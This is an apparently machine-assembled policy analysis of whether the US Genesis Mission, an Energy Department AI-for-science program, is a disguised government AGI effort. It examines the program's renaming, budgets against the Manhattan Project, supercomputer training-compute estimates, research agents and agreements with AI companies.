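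The Department of Energy adopted the same definition. Its page *What is Super Intelligence?* describes SI as a broad area that includes "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The rest of the page shows signs of a find-and-replace from "AI" to "SI". The department writes that its research since the 1960s laid the foundations for SI, and it refers to "the SI models we rely on today". Neither statement would make sense if SI meant superintelligence. The editors also missed some uses of "AI", so a heading reads "AI testbeds" and the sentence under it describes "SI testbeds".

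The Genesis documents changed in the same way.

| Subject | Wording in the order or in July 2026 | Wording after 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Platform | "an integrated AI platform" | "an integrated SI platform" |
| Project awards | "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery" | "Super Intelligence for Science" |
| Training for students | "the application of AI to scientific domains" | a "Super Intelligence (SI)-ready scientific workforce" |

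The last phrase comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026), which announces a program for about 100 doctoral students. They would learn AI alongside a scientific or engineering subject and spend time at a national laboratory and a company. The order had called for such fellowships ten months earlier.

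The new term, "SI", is at its most confusing in the October project awards. According to the Department of Energy announcement, MOAT-Core will develop "a shared SI platform across National Laboratories" to run and design particle accelerators. Without that stated purpose, the quoted words could describe a state superintelligence program. Another project, MAESTRO, will build "an SI platform" for managing underground reservoirs of geothermal energy, but its full name still includes "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that half of the 12 project entries still contained the old term.

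News reports add to the confusion. Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word while the president's term is two capitalized words, but her article also uses the one-word form for the government's new name. Someone who reads only a headline about "superintelligence" at the Energy Department can't tell which meaning applies.

### The missing definition

The meaning of SI could still change. Under the renaming order, Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition and any changes to the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have been public by 6 December, when Giella still said the borrowed definition was in force. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, since his task under the order is to submit a proposal, which has no legal force until Congress passes it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has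 predicted that Congress will not use "SI" for AI in general. He would keep the term for a frontier language model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

If Congress keeps the broad meaning, "SI" in later Genesis documents will still mean "AI". If it adopts something like Lieu's meaning, an award for "SI models" would become a claim about frontier systems, and the department would have to stop using the term for accelerator controls or explain why it still does. Until then, a reader can replace "SI" with "AI" in any federal document and see whether the sentence still suggests anything unusual. The October awards suggest nothing unusual when read this way.

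The renaming makes innocent projects look alarming, and it would also make a real superintelligence program easier to overlook. Before 29 September 2026, the word "superintelligence" in a government document was a reason to look closer, as it was with the Scientific Superintelligence Lab. Now the department could announce both a project to build a superintelligent system and a project to manage geothermal wells as "an SI platform".

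### How much weight words can bear

Officials wrote all these texts knowing that journalists, members of Congress and foreign governments would read them, and would have left out any secret purpose. Reading the texts more closely therefore can't rule one out. They are better evidence about programs that officials have no wish to hide. The order shows fairly clearly that the president wanted faster AI development as part of a race, and that he assigned the Energy Department to apply AI to science.

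The Manhattan Project comparison might count slightly against a disguise, since someone hiding an AGI program would be taking a strange risk by opening its founding document with a famous secret weapons program. This is weak evidence, because speechwriters often use the comparison and may not have thought about how it would sound. The department's AI office also used it on the Scientific Superintelligence Lab page to argue for sharing scientific data.

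Changes to the program's operative text would be a better reason to reconsider its purpose than another speech about the atomic bomb. The president could remove "domain-specific" from the description of the models, add AI research to the priority fields, or ask for yearly comparisons with the best general models. Any of these would change what officials have to build or measure.

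## How do its money and command compare with the Manhattan Project?

The order compares the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition. Budgets and management are better evidence of whether it is a disguised AGI program, because an attempt to build AGI would need a lot of money and someone with the authority to spend it on one thing. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compiles the historical figures.

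| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Federal energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A moon landing and safe return | Several, sometimes in conflict |
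| Main customer | Government | Government | Private companies |

The Manhattan Project cost less than a quarter as much as Apollo, but the government spent the money in five years, when the economy was much smaller, so both programs reached the same share of GDP. The Manhattan Project's budget also grew, from an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 to a final cost of $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. A small first-year budget for Genesis therefore doesn't prove that the program will stay small.

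### What Genesis has received

Genesis started without its own appropriation. Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the order relied on redeploying existing resources. The Energy Department has since announced two main rounds of funding: more than $320 million in December 2025 for AI models, robotics and automated laboratories, and a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026.

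Much of the December money went to older programs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the department had first opened some of the awards in 2024. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists $79 million, a quarter of the package, for SciDAC, an existing scientific computing program, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. Another $40 million went to a shared science cloud and $30 million to a consortium that develops AI models.

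As Lockwood understands it, the March money came out of other offices' research budgets, and the department then invited those offices to compete for it. Gil denies diverting research funds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science policy think tank, supports part of Lockwood's account. It found that most of the money in both rounds came from the department's regular appropriations, including the Office of Science's budget of about $8 billion a year. Some came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the nuclear security agency.

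For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to Wilkinson. In November Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

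The Manhattan Project got money from Congress much more easily. Stine writes that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark" about the work.

### What the $5 billion covers

The largest figure in circulation is the "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced in July 2026. The White House release describes it as federal commitments from more than 15 agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. It gives no breakdown by agency or year, but several agencies published their own figures:

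- The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).
- The National Science Foundation announced $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories, $83 million for data services and $100 million for new datasets, as Skinner (2026) reported.
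- The Energy Department put over $250 million from its own budget into the research awards, according to AIP.
- The Interior Department counted about $110 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, in *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

These amounts add up to about $2.4 billion, less than half the total. The rest presumably comes from NASA, the health agencies and other participants.

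It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new. Interior's count includes fiscal 2025, which ended eight weeks before the president signed the order. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's top science official said on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Some of the Genesis money is therefore probably existing research money that has been relabeled or redirected.

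Skinner also says the Energy Department's 278 projects share up to $5 billion, which can't be right. That would average $18 million per project, but Lockwood puts Phase I grants at under $1 million and Phase II grants at about $5 million. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* notes that the department gave no total when it announced the awards, which may explain the confusion.

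### The gap in money

The lower of Berg and Ho's two figures for an AI Manhattan Project comes from applying the original's peak share of GDP to the American economy of 2025, which was worth about $30.5 trillion:

0.4% × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion a year

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a year of Genesis funding.

| Measure of Genesis funding | Amount | $122 billion is larger by a factor of |
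|---|---|---|
| Senate draft ceiling for 2027 | $468 million | 261 |
| The Energy Department's two funding rounds | $613 million | 199 |
| Rejected request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | 102 |
| All federal commitments, as if spent in one year | $5 billion | 24 |

The second row is probably the fairest comparison, though it still makes Genesis look larger than it is, because some of the grants last several years. The Manhattan Project ended up costing fifteen times its first estimate. If the funding in that row grew by the same factor, it would reach about $9 billion, or a thirteenth of $122 billion.

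Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP is a demanding test because the economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the project's cost of $22 billion in 2008 dollars is about $33 billion today, or $6.6 billion a year. That annual figure is 11 times the Energy Department's two rounds. It is only about a third more than the full $5 billion, but the agencies will spend that over more than one year.

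A company trying to build the most capable general models is a better comparison, because neither method measures what it costs to compete in AI now. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $52.5 billion of capital spending for 2024, mostly on servers and data centers. This was about 86 times the Energy Department's two Genesis rounds and ten times the entire $5 billion. The figure includes equipment that serves search and cloud customers, but it leaves out researchers' salaries. It also dates from the year before the order, and the industry has spent much more since then.

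Genesis's known budget therefore can't fund a rival to the frontier AI companies. One training run costs far less than a company spends in a year, so $613 million might pay for a run if the department bought nothing else. But the department has divided the money among hundreds of scientific projects, a cloud system and older programs. If the state is building AGI through Genesis, the rest of the money must come from a secret budget, for which these figures provide no evidence, or from the companies' own resources.

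### One goal against 26

IFP's main criticism is that the mission lacks focus, since "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26." It recommended that the department choose a handful of challenges, set measurable outcomes for them, and decide whether the challenges or the Platform came first. The department's March call for proposals named 21 priority areas that only partly overlapped with the 26 challenges. After IFP published its advice, the administration lengthened the list of challenges to 33 at the July summit.

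$613 million is not much for so many goals. Divided equally among the original 26 challenges, it comes to about $24 million each. For comparison, IFP cites the Janelia Research Campus, a nonprofit institute that has a budget of about $100 million a year and plans to work entirely on using AI to understand the brain of one tiny fish.

The department has a political reason to keep the list long. Each national laboratory works on different problems, so IFP expects that dropping some of them would cause friction inside the department and with the members of Congress whose states lose out. The same pressure would make it hard to shift the program's budget to a single AI model.

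A program with 33 challenges could still be an AGI program, because a sufficiently general system could help with all of them. But the department doesn't seem to be planning on such a system. IFP concluded from the challenge descriptions that off-the-shelf language models would not be enough and that researchers would need to develop specialized models for many of the problems.

Of the three programs in Stine's study, Genesis looks most like the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. That program also had several goals, depended on companies to use the results, and eventually came under the Energy Department. But its peak annual spending, as a share of GDP, would equal about $30 billion today, roughly 50 times the two Genesis rounds.

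### Who is in command?

The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project through a single office under General Leslie Groves. The project pursued two bomb fuels at once because nobody was sure which production method would work. According to Berg and Ho, it also had an AAA priority rating, which forced suppliers to meet its needs first.

Official statements differ on who leads Genesis. NASA names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, while the Energy Department names Gil. Agencies bring their own money, and universities lead most of the projects the department selected in July.

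Girishankar and Borges describe Genesis as an attempt to coordinate a scattered research system "without emergency powers." This is difficult partly because combining the Platform's many data sources takes legal agreements, security rules and trust, which a president can't create by executive order. Girishankar and Borges warn that invoking the Manhattan Project is no substitute for reforming the institutions that do the research.

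In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misguiding AI policy. She singles out three parts of the comparison for closer study: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On command, she notes that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of frontier AI companies decide when to release their models. The harm from a release would also come later and less directly, when other people misuse the model. Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

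Her argument is about AI policy in general, but it identifies the decisions that matter for a state AGI program. Nothing in the order lets Kratsios, Wright or Gil tell OpenAI or Google what to train, when to stop or whether to release the result. Genesis has directors, but they lack the authority over general models that would set a state AGI program apart.

Congress also knows far more about Genesis than it did about the bomb. When members asked about the Manhattan Project during the war, the secretary of war discouraged further questions and visits to its sites. Gil says he has spent months giving congressional committees demonstrations and technical help. The department also advertised for volunteers to review the project proposals, a step Lockwood calls highly unusual. This openness applies to the scientific awards, and outsiders can't learn much from it about the department's classified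 work.

### Can a small budget direct private money?

The low budget would matter less if the government were using it to direct the companies' much larger resources. AIP quotes an article in which Gil and a co-author called for "joint investments in computing infrastructure" between government and industry. IFP suggests that the department might achieve more by coordinating others and reducing their risks than by trying to lead in computing, because companies spend far more on it.

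Private partners had committed more than $800 million to Genesis by July (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026). By November the total was $2.5 billion, about four times the money in the Energy Department's two rounds. But the October commitments consist of AI tools and computing credits. Companies set the prices of their own products, so the credits may cost them much less than the stated value.

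GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) also reports a $1 billion partnership with Japan. Together with the federal $5 billion and industry's $2.5 billion, that makes $8.5 billion. Even if the partners spent all of it in one year, it would be about a fourteenth of $122 billion.

The amount could be misleading if officials controlled how the companies used their other resources. Officials do have some influence. The March call required large teams to include a private partner, and Skinner counts 157 companies among the 342 institutions in the July projects. But a company that joins such a team only has to work on the department's problem, such as a reactor design, without changing its plans for its next general model.

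In Berg and Ho's definition of an AI Manhattan Project, the government starts the effort, combines private computing power under its control, and invests a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The government did start Genesis, but it has invested far too little to meet this definition, and the companies have contributed only a small part of their computing power. OpenAI's $200 million gives scientists access to its products, but OpenAI still decides what to train on the rest of its computers.

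## Could its machines and models produce a general AI?

Genesis's grants are too small to fund a rival to the frontier AI companies, but they don't include the full value of the Energy Department's new supercomputers. If one of these machines is large enough to train a leading general model, the small grant budget is weaker evidence against a disguised AGI program.

### The four supercomputers

The department announced four AI supercomputers about four weeks before the president signed the order. On 27 October 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The next day NVIDIA (2025) announced Solstice and Equinox, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. All four rely on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once and that developers use to train most large AI models.

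| Machine | GPUs | Date | Who pays | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No firm date | Public-private partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Energy Department researchers |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for the first half of 2026 | Same partnership | Energy Department researchers |
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI355X | Planned for early 2026, live by November 2026 | The department and AMD | National laboratories and research institutions |
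| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028, open to users in 2029 | The department and private partners | Scientific users |

Lux opened first, several months late. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on 20 November that "the first Genesis Mission supercomputer" was live. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reported that Lux had just entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, at number 14. If Lux was the first, Equinox has probably missed its date. Solstice matters most for AGI, but its builders gave no date for it, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. The department's anniversary review counted only one new supercomputer, so Solstice is probably still a plan.

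Private companies share the cost. Oak Ridge's supercomputing center describes AMD as "co-investing" in Lux, and TechInformed puts Lux and Discovery together at more than $1 billion. Converge Digest describes Lux as a cloud platform on which many groups can train and run models at once. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Lux will serve fusion, fission, materials, quantum research, manufacturing and the electricity grid. While Argonne waits for its machines, Oracle is giving researchers access to Nvidia chips elsewhere, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.

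These uses fit an applied science program. So does the timing, since the department chose the machines before Genesis existed. *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, a statement from Argonne's computing center, links Solstice and Equinox to a different executive order, on data center permits.

However, one account of the Argonne machines, Particle.news' *Nvidia and Oracle Join DOE to Build Solstice and Equinox AI Supercomputers*, lists "training of frontier models" among their uses. This news aggregator's summary may only mean large models for research, since scientists sometimes use "frontier model" loosely for any very large model and the same sentence mentions "agentic AI scientists". But 100,000 Blackwell chips could train either research models or general-purpose ones.

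### How long would a frontier training run take?

Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Until recently, outsiders had to guess this number for most leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records.

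Solstice could perform that many in under two weeks. A Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

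A chip's speed depends heavily on how it stores numbers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports up to 2,200 "AI exaflops" for the two Argonne machines together, or 2 × 10^16 operations a second per chip. This is eight times the figure above because it counts operations on much shorter, less precise numbers. Developers can't simply train a whole model that way, so the lower figure is safer. The run would take about six days if they used an 8-bit format, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit, and 23 days if they achieved only 20% of the 16-bit speed.

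Kaplan's "most" also allows for larger runs. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26. He uses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next big model. The table applies the same assumptions to these sizes.

| Training compute | Comparison | Solstice | Equinox |
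|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | More than most Claude models of 2026 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 | 35 days | 347 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big model | 174 days | 4.8 years |

Lux may also be large enough. OLCF lists the speed of each Lux chip as 5 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format. At 40% of that speed, about 5,800 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

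The department will therefore probably have enough raw computing power for a training run the size of a recent Claude model's, and may have it already. Defenders of Genesis can't argue that its machines are too small. A run of the size Nesov expects next would be much harder, because it would occupy all of Solstice for almost six months.

### What else would it need?

Performing 10^26 operations would not by itself give the department a model as good as Claude. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a national laboratory using published methods would need more than 10^26 operations to reach the same quality. Nesov estimates that the training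 methods that became available in 2026 have the same effect as using about three times as much computing. Without them, a 12-day run on Solstice would take 35 days.

The methods are also improving quickly. Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR, an independent AI evaluator, studied how well 13 OpenAI models predict code they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Extra computing power may explain part of this change. Either way, a state program that copied the best methods of 2025 would already be well behind.

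Prediction error mostly reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* uses Kaplan's data to show how much this second stage can matter. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A government project would need thousands of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and staff who know how to train models on them. Scientists at the national laboratories could write excellent tasks in physics or chemistry, but a general model needs practice in much more than science.

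Experiments are probably a bigger obstacle than the final run. Twelve days on 100,000 chips is about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost $83 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of this money goes on running Claude for customers, but a tenth of the total would pay for 12 such runs. A company uses that computing power to try many ideas at smaller scale, discard most of them, and repeat runs that fail.

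The department would also have to take machine time away from scientists. If it divided Solstice equally among the 297 projects it counts in the first-year cohort, each would have about 337 chips and would need more than nine years to perform 10^26 operations. A single project using the whole machine would need 12 days. A run on a quarter of the chips would take about 46 days and would be easier for other users to overlook.

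A record of who used Solstice, and for how long, would therefore be better evidence about AGI than the number of chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate their computing. The department could do the same for its unclassified machines. This would be harder for the machines that its nuclear security agency plans for Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026), because they may be used for weapons work.

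### Scientific models and general models

A large computer can train many kinds of model, but the departments' projects mostly produce models of a particular part of nature. Making such a model bigger doesn't make it general.

A scientific foundation model may be trained in almost the same way as a language model, which splits text into small pieces called tokens and learns to predict them. The TREASURE project at Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab) applies the idea of tokens to particle physics. Physicists usually analyze the data from each collider experiment separately. Fermilab is putting data from different detectors into a common form so that a foundation model can learn from all of them. The Department of Energy hopes this will give better measurements of the Higgs boson and reveal particles or forces that current theory doesn't include.

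The models differ mainly in what they learn from and what they can produce. The table also includes MALA, a materials science tool from Sandia National Laboratories.

| | General model | TREASURE | MALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, code and images on almost every subject | Particle collisions from several detectors | Physics calculations on materials |
| Training goal | Predict text, then succeed at many kinds of task | Find patterns that hold across experiments | Match the result of a slower calculation |
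| Output | Text, code and actions on a computer | Analyses of collisions | The electronic structure of a material |

MALA shows how valuable a narrow model can be. Physicists use density functional theory to calculate how electrons behave in a material, but the method slows down so much as atoms are added that they can usually treat only a few hundred. Sandia and a German partner, the Center for Advanced Systems Understanding, trained MALA to predict the results of these calculations. It is more than 5,000 times faster than the original method for 2,000 atoms, and researchers have used it on more than 100,000. MALA won a research award in 2023, two years before the order, so Genesis didn't create the tool but is distributing it.

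The October awards are similarly narrow. An MIT team will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside atomic nuclei, and a University of Washington team will build tools for designing enzymes, according to the US Department of Energy.

A language model trained on the papers, code and data of every science would be harder to classify. Scientific papers contain a lot of mathematics and reasoning, so such a model could develop abilities far outside any one field. An outsider would need to know its size, training compute and scores on general tests to judge whether it was an attempt at AGI. None of the projects that the department features on its challenges page fits this description, though the page gives no model sizes.

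### Research agents

The program's agents look more like general AI than its scientific models do. Los Alamos National Laboratory built URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, a group of agents that divide up a research project. One plans the steps, and others write and run code, summarize papers, search the web, or suggest and improve hypotheses. A scientist can give URSA a broad goal and let it work through several stages. Researchers have used it to look for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, and the department has adapted it for the Platform.

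URSA reads papers on any subject and writes code, so it needs a language model with broad abilities. The department doesn't name URSA's model on its page, but an existing general model is the most likely choice, given Gil's plan to adapt existing models. TREASURE and MALA, by contrast, get their abilities from physics data, not from a chatbot.

URSA's generality therefore probably comes from a model that someone else trained. Los Alamos adds the instructions, the scientific software and the division of labor between agents. These additions can make the system much more useful, and the government may learn a lot about managing advanced AI from them. But if the agents gain a new general ability because a company releases a better model, the company has made the advance.

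Other laboratories use agents for narrower jobs. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, agents choose the conditions for separating valuable metals from waste, study the results and choose again. They have recovered magnesium from the salty water that comes up with oil and gas, and samarium from old magnets. The department says this method can cut the search for a good process from months or years to days.

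### Could the agents improve AI itself?

The best argument for taking the suspicion seriously is that these agents could do AI research. That work consists largely of reading papers, forming an idea, writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. URSA already does versions of all five in other fields. AI research would be easier for it than chemistry because every experiment runs on a computer, with no need for a robot to handle samples. If the agents found a better way to train models, the laboratories could use it to build better agents, which could then look for further improvements. A program that began with fusion capsules might reach AGI this way without having started by training a general model from scratch.

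AI already speeds up AI research at the frontier companies, so this loop is more than a theory. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli's explanation also shows why agents alone wouldn't be enough. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

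(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

If agents increased research labor tenfold and computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. With ten times as much of both, it would be ten times as fast. The exact figures are uncertain, but more labor isn't enough because researchers need computing to test which ideas work. Genesis agents would compete for computing with hundreds of scientific projects, while Anthropic and OpenAI can give their own agents priority. The companies also have their best models before anyone else does. If automated research leads to AGI, it will probably do so first at a company.

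That comparison doesn't settle what the department is trying to do, since it could be pursuing AGI slowly. The projects are better evidence, and a few come close to AI research.

Researchers on Fermilab's AXESS project want AI to turn a list of requirements into a finished chip design quickly. AI depends on chips, but these are for space, intense radiation and extreme cold. A company designing a chip to train AI wants it to do as many operations as possible per unit of electricity in an ordinary data center. Some of the design software might be useful for both, though a factory would still need months to make the chips.

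Several projects develop algorithms, mostly for quantum computers. A Harvard team is working on quantum error correction. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports a separate effort, Quantum Genesis, to deploy a fault-tolerant quantum computer for research by 2028. Such a machine would help with certain calculations in physics and chemistry, but today's general AI models run on GPUs and don't need one.

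The list of challenges also includes laboratories that AI runs by itself. Building them requires progress in AI agents, but a laboratory where AI chooses the chemistry experiments is judged by its results in chemistry.

A project at Argonne probably has the method closest to automated AI research. Physicists want to run nuclear calculations on quantum computers, and they can set up each calculation in a great many ways. Argonne's agents will treat every design choice as a point in a network, try different paths through it, and score the results for accuracy, error and resource use. An AI company could search for a better training method in much the same way. It would replace the quantum design choices with choices about a model's structure and data, and score each path by how well the trained model performed.

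A small team could make that change without a new order or much money, and could test it on small models. But each test of whether an improvement still works at frontier scale would require its own large training run, and someone in the department would have to take thousands of GPUs away from other scientists to run it.

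## What do the frontier AI companies give and get?

The Genesis agents that look most like general AI probably run on models that companies train. So if the program is contributing to AGI, it is most likely doing so through its dealings with those companies.

### The agreements

At the launch in November 2025, the department named Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among its collaborators, but Béchard reported in *Scientific American* that their exact contribution was unknown. xAI was not yet on the list, according to IBTimes UK's *US Genesis Mission Leaves Out xAI*.

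On 18 December the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the signatories, along with chip makers, cloud providers and start-ups, but not Meta.

A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate and leaves the details to later contracts. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with a path to "potential follow-on agreements" on specific projects. As described, the memorandum does not commit OpenAI to train a model or the government to buy one.

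The companies also seem to have joined voluntarily. According to the Department of Energy, every signatory had either responded to a request for information or already had a project with the department. Radical AI, a New York start-up with no such project, "went back and forth" over its memorandum until the terms matched the company's expertise, its chief executive told FedScoop. If officials had been ordering companies to take part, they would have had little reason to negotiate with a start-up.

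More specific arrangements followed.

| Arrangement | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | 18 December 2025 | Records an intention to cooperate |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | Launched 9 February 2026 | Gives members one point of contact and helps them find research partners |
| Partner commitments | July and October 2026 | Companies promise credits, access to models, expertise and some money |
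| Funding agreement | Template of July 2026 | The department pays a team to carry out a research project |
| Bridge agreement | Template of March 2026 | A national laboratory and a company or university work together without paying each other |

A company doesn't have to join the consortium to get research money, and winning an award doesn't make it a member.

### What each company provides

OpenAI was working with the national laboratories well before the order. It took part in the February 2025 event where more than 1,000 scientists tested frontier models. It also installed reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, and worked with Los Alamos on ways to measure how safely scientists can use AI in a biology laboratory.

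OpenAI's first commitments to Genesis were modest compared with the $200 million pledge in October. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, OpenAI offered about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding agent, or about $2,000 each. It promised another $3 million for two large scientific campaigns, including a search for better superconductors. It also offered researchers up to $10 million in model use for $2.5 million and gave some laboratory leaders early access to selected models.

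Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" in December 2025 but worded its offer cautiously, saying it "seeks to provide" access to Claude and a team of engineers. The engineers could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic had already worked with the department, developing a classifier for nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration and introducing Claude at Lawrence Livermore.

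Google offered tools to all 17 laboratories. Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* lists AI co-scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms. Google had already used AlphaEvolve for AI research, to make the training of its own language models more efficient. A scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is using it to explore problems in pure mathematics.

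In July Google added $40 million in credits and AI use. It also promised tens of thousands of laboratory staff a free year of Gemini for Government, a version of its general model (Kohli and Narain, 2026, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*). One laboratory has used Gemini to cut microscope calibration from over 90 minutes to about 13. When the year ends, the laboratories will have to pay for Gemini, negotiate another free period or give it up, so Google has an ordinary commercial reason for the offer.

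xAI's part is the least clear. The department's December announcement gives the company's name and nothing about what it would contribute.

### What moves in each direction

| | Main direction | What goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From companies to laboratories | Scientists' feedback on the models |
| Scientific data | From laboratories to project teams, which may include companies | Data that companies choose to contribute |
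| Computing time | From companies to researchers, mostly as credits | Time on laboratory machines for joint projects |
| Expert staff | Company engineers help laboratories | Scientists test models and write problems for them |

The companies are giving computing time to the program. They are also building supercomputers with the Department of Energy, and the announced users of those machines are researchers.

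The companies' clearest gain is the scientists' expertise. OpenAI says the scientists at its 2025 event gave "structured feedback to inform future system development". Anthropic plans to use what it learns at the laboratories to improve its tools. The companies want this help because few people can tell whether a model's answer about plasma physics is right.

The help is worth little to OpenAI financially, though. If 1,000 scientists each spent eight hours on the event, and an hour of their time is worth $150, OpenAI received $1.2 million of expert work. Even if the feedback is worth ten times that, $12 million is minor for a company that can pledge $200 million in services to a single program.

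### Who owns the results?

Section 5(c) of the order, which covers outside partners, leaves the ownership rules to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must prepare standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Partners must follow strict rules on cybersecurity, classification and exports, and the Secretary must set up vetting procedures for everyone who wants to use the Platform. The order's text in the Federal Register gives officials no power to take a company's model or tell the company what to train.

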